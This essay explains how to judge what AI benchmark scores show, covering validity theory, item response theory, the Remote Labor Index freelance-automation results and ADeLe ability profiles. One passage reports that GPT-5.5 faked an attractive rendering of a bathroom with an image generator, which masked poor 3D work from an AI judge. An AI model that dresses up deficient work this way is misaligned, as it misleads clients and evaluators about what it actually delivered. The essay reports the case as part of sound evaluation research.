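A buyer who has settled on a benchmark and its weights still has to decide what the result is evidence for. Suppose an accountancy firm is considering a model that answered 180 of 200 bookkeeping exam questions correctly, or 90%. People at the firm could draw four conclusions from that, and each goes further than the one before:

| Claim | Added assumption | Evidence that would support it | Usual way it fails |
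|---|---|---|---|
| The model scored 90% under these conditions | The marking was right and the conditions were as described | Published answers, repeated runs, a search for leaked questions | The model saw the questions in training |
| It would score about 90% on similar questions | These 200 questions represent the rest | Random sampling from a defined range, a margin of error | The questions cover a narrow part of the range |
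| It would do as well in other settings | Whatever the exam leaves out makes little difference | Trials on real work | Real work differs from the exam |
| It has high general ability | There is such an ability, and the score reflects it | Good predictions about very different work | Nobody has defined the ability |

Even the first claim can be false. "Exam conditions" normally means that the candidate has not seen the answers, but the training data for some models included the fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The firm could check for a leak by writing 50 new questions of the same difficulty. If the score dropped from 90% to 60%, that would be the likely reason.

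The second claim depends on how the questions were chosen. If all 200 are a random sample from a large collection, the margin of error is about 4 points either way. But suppose they cover ten randomly chosen topics, with 20 questions on each, and marks on questions about the same topic correlate at 0.2. The variance of the average is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large. The 200 questions give only as much precision as about 42 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 9 points.

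Testing the model on more exam questions cannot establish the third claim. Exam questions come with all the figures needed to answer them, while a client's records have missing receipts and payments entered twice. The firm's software may also give the model different tools and memory than the tester's harness does. Someone has to try the model on real accounts to find out whether these differences matter.

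The fourth claim could be true even if the other three were false. A highly intelligent model might have memorized the exam, and then its score would not be evidence of its intelligence.

### Validity as an argument

Psychologists who study testing have long treated validity as something to argue for. In an influential 1989 chapter, Samuel Messick held that testers must justify how they interpret and use scores, and that judging validity includes considering the consequences of using the test. Michael Kane later turned the idea into a procedure. The tester writes down every step from the answers to the conclusion, then looks for evidence on the steps most likely to be wrong. Kane's steps run from the performance to a score, to an expected score on similar tasks, and finally to performance outside the test, much like the first three claims in the table.

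How much evidence a step needs depends on the decision. If the accountancy firm uses the exam to choose three models for a trial, a mistake wastes a few days. If it uses the exam to replace a bookkeeper, it could lose clients through a mistake, so it needs good evidence for the third claim. Neither decision depends on the fourth claim. Under the stricter definition of validity from Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, the attribute must exist and cause the scores. That definition therefore matters much more to someone announcing the world's most intelligent model than to someone buying a model.

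### How often benchmark makers have the evidence

The review by Bean and colleagues is the best guide to how often benchmark makers offer such an argument. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "benchmark" and "language model", which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445.

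The second claim requires a statistical comparison of results, but only about one in six of these articles made one. For the third claim, 31.2% of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. For claims about a broader ability, 35.2% of the articles compared the benchmark with others meant to measure something similar.

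The 53.4% figure for articles with any evidence of validity is generous, because it includes cases where the authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The judgments were also difficult. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement was only a little over halfway between chance and perfect. The sample leaves out company-run indices, so the results don't establish whether those are better or worse.

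Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the validity of existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If several benchmarks all measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly, and their rankings should agree less with those from benchmarks of something else. For abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks of the same ability mostly did rank models similarly, but their rankings did not agree less with those from benchmarks of other abilities. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as closely as with one another.

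Sharing a format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did, in a regression that included both. The BBQ benchmark is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy scores agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

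A large general factor would produce the overlap between reasoning and knowledge, so someone who believes in general intelligence could cite the overlap as support. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove such a factor before comparing the benchmarks. But model size or shared training text could also produce the overlap. Whatever the cause, a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is poor evidence for a reasoning ability separate from knowledge.

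### One set of answers, several abilities

Even if everyone accepts a model's answers, inferring its ability from them requires a theory of how ability produces answers. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators nearly always assume such a theory without stating it. The simplest theory is that every question is equally informative, so ability is the average mark.

Item response theory, which the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, can give different ability estimates to models with the same percentage score. Suppose two questions are equally hard, but the first has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 2, so the second separates strong models from weak ones more sharply. Model A gets only the first right, and model B gets only the second right. Both score 50%, but A's most likely ability is 0.42 units below the questions' difficulty, and B's is 0.42 units above it.

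A third group of theories describes ability as a set of skills. If solving 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, a model that answers correctly has both skills, unless it guessed. When either of two skills is enough to solve a problem, a correct answer shows only that the model has at least one of them.

Jo and Wilson applied four theories to seven small open models on eight tasks. Averages and item response theory generally gave the same ranking, which is reassuring for people who only want to know which model is best. The skill theories gave different explanations for why models failed. The models did badly at recommending films, and under one theory this counted as weak social reasoning because the theory included no other skill that could explain it. Another theory included world knowledge as a separate skill, and it produced markedly higher estimates of the models' social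 reasoning from the same answers.

Jo and Wilson did not try to decide which theory was correct, but an experiment could help. If the models lacked only knowledge of films, describing the films in the prompt should improve their recommendations a lot. If the models were bad at judging what people like, the descriptions should help much less.

Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators publish an "evaluation card" with their results. It has four parts, which the accountancy firm might fill in like this:

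- **What a higher score means:** the model answers a larger share of bookkeeping questions correctly.
- **How the tasks are structured:** each question needs arithmetic and knowledge of accounting rules.
- **What varies and what stays fixed:** the wording varies, while the tools and reasoning effort stay the same.
- **Whether other theories give the same result:** the ranking of models is unchanged if harder questions count for more.

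They consider the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools, and that developers need a quick number more than a theory. They reply that using a quick number still means assuming something about which variation matters. They are right, but a developer who only wants to know whether yesterday's change helped can safely leave most of the card blank. Filling it in matters more when the same number appears in a launch announcement. A completed card would make the assumptions easier to challenge, though they could still be false.

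### Did exam scores predict paid work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to check the third claim. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought finished jobs from freelancers. Each of the 240 projects includes the client's brief, the files needed and the freelancer's finished work. The projects include architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The freelancers took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

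An AI agent receives the brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

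In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, a rate of 2.5%. The other five agents each completed between two and five. Some failures were basic, such as an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because almost all the work failed. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time.

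The rate then rose quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in July 2026. In November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, with GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. The table sets these results beside general scores from the ECI:

| Model | Released | ECI | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
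| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 161.7 (Pro version) | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | about 173 | 41.3% |

Exam-style scores did not predict how many freelance projects a model could complete. GPT-5 scored 87% on a set of competition mathematics problems but completed only four of the 240 projects. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. About four in five of its freelance projects still fell short of the professional's work. The two kinds of percentage measure different things, so there was no reason to expect them to match, and the 98% did not show that the model could do nearly anything.

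Apart from the tie at 150, ranking the models by ECI puts them in order of automation rate, but so does ranking them by release date. The near-ties are more informative. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are less than a point apart on the ECI, but GPT-5.5 completed 15 projects and Fable 5 completed 38, a gap too large to put down to luck in the choice of projects. Part of the gap may come from the test setup. The ECI figure is for the Pro version of GPT-5.5, while the freelance test used the ordinary one, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. The Center for AI Safety set the higher limit because Fable 5 cost more to run and it wanted most projects to finish within the budget.

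Early rankings on the Remote Labor Index were weak evidence too. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Gemini 3 Pro has a rate of 1.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 2.08%, a difference of two projects. Gemini had shared first place on version 3 of the exam-style Intelligence Index, but a difference of two projects is too small to show that the index failed.

Both kinds of score rose, so exams predicted the direction of progress. Predicting the amount would have been harder. In July 2026, someone could have drawn the ECI's S-shaped curve through two known results and extended it to an ECI score of 173. A curve through GPT-5 and Fable 5 forecasts about 59%, and one through GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 forecasts about 20%. The actual result, 41.3%, is near the middle of that range, but the range is too wide for workforce planning.

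The rise also reflects both better models and better setups. The early agents had a budget of $30 per project. By July, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized its work as a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety found that this criticism improved the results.

Other ways of predicting performance on the projects also failed. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but models succeeded no less often on freelance projects that took professionals longer. Models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a person, such as transcribing music, yet they could finish coding work in minutes that would take a person hours.

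The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it so that its average matched human verdicts on earlier models. It still ranked the newer models correctly, but it put GPT-5.5's acceptance rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the 6.3% from human evaluators. In one project GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive view of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see how poor the real work was.

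Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work support the same conclusion. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% on average, but Hong found in November that even newer models did not meet the standard for an employee. A model can meet two-thirds of a rubric's criteria without completing two-thirds of the jobs. If a usable report needs correct data, sound analysis and a clear chart, a model that always gets two of the three right never produces one.

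Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks and real work diverge: benchmark makers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, they prefer tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train for the test. The Remote Labor Index avoids much of this, but it covers only 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork. It also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so even a rate of 100% would not show that a model could do those jobs.

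### A profile instead of a number

An architect considering Fable 5.2 would want to know which 41% of projects it can do. One way to find out is to replace the single score with a profile of the model's abilities on several scales. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues developed a method for this called ADeLe ("General scales...", *Nature*, 2026). Statistical approaches, such as the four-axis extension of the ECI, instead derive their dimensions from the scores themselves.

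In a summary, the ADeLe Team describes 18 scales, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of several sciences. Experts described each level of demand on each scale, and the researchers use these descriptions to rate every question. They run a model on the questions and measure how its success rate falls as each demand rises. The level at which it succeeds half the time can serve as a measure of its ability on that scale.

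Here is an invented example with three scales. The model has an ability of 4 in calculation, 5 in knowledge and 3 in attention, and the two tasks make different demands:

| | Calculation | Knowledge | Attention | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 4 | 5 | 3 | |
| Task 1 demands | 3 | 3 | 2 | 76% |
| Task 2 demands | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12% |

These predictions assume that each ability has its own S-shaped curve with a slope of 2, and that the model needs all three abilities to succeed. On task 1, the model exceeds the demands by 1, 2 and 1 levels, which gives chances of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.88, with a product of 0.76. On task 2, it easily exceeds the demands in calculation and knowledge but falls one level short in attention, where its chance is only 0.12. Each task's demands add up to 8, so a forecast based on total difficulty would treat the two tasks as equal.

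The ADeLe Team fits its predictions to each model's real results, so it does not have to assume that rule. It tested the predictions on 15 models and reports their AUROC, which is the probability that the method gave a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks. The averages over all 15 models were 0.82 and 0.80.

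The small drop on unfamiliar tasks is the most impressive part of the result, because people want general scores mainly to predict performance on untested work. The team also says that many scales predict substantially better than one. But AUROC measures only how well the predictions are ordered. Halving every predicted chance of success would leave it unchanged but badly mislead a firm relying on the percentages. The models are also old. The newest were from the generation of OpenAI's o1, and the team calls for an update to cover stronger models and agents.

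The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. The team compared the demands of 14 benchmarks with what their makers claimed to test. For each benchmark, they took all the dimensions that were either claimed or measured and calculated the percentage that were both. SciBench had the highest percentage, at 40%, and nine of the 14 had zero.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* builds a profile differently. It treats a model's size as an influence on several separate capabilities, to avoid mistaking size for a capability. On data from a public leaderboard, this approach was better at predicting results on benchmarks it had not used than an earlier method that forecasts from the principal components of existing benchmark scores.

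### Whose scales?

ADeLe does remove one kind of relativity, because a model's level on a written scale does not depend on which other models took the test. Its ECI, by contrast, can change when Epoch AI adds other models to the fit. The scales can also record abilities that a factor analysis would miss because the models do not differ in them. If every model of a generation can spell perfectly and none can remember yesterday's conversation, neither spelling nor memory will appear as a factor, but a rating scale can still record that spelling is high and memory is low.

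People still had to choose the 18 scales and decide where each level begins. A model at level 3 for both volume and knowledge has the same level on both scales, but according to Romero and colleagues' estimates, its profile is very uneven by human standards. Profiles also depend on the test setup and the judge, just as totals do. For example, a harness that deletes a model's notes could lower its apparent memory or attention.

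The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published a different set of scales from ADeLe's in 2025, with experts assigning the levels. The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of scales is "not that relevant" as long as researchers use real results to find which scales predict each model's success. This is plausible for predictions, because two sets of scales can divide up ability differently and still predict the same successes. But the choice does matter for the profile itself, since merging GPT-5's two long-term memory scores into one hid its zero for storage.

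A profile does not rank two models either, unless one is at least as good as the other on every scale. Otherwise, a buyer has to compare them on particular tasks. The accountancy firm could rate a sample of its bookkeeping jobs on the 18 scales, predict each model's success on those jobs and then check the predictions with a small trial. A law firm using the same profiles might rank the models differently because its jobs are different.
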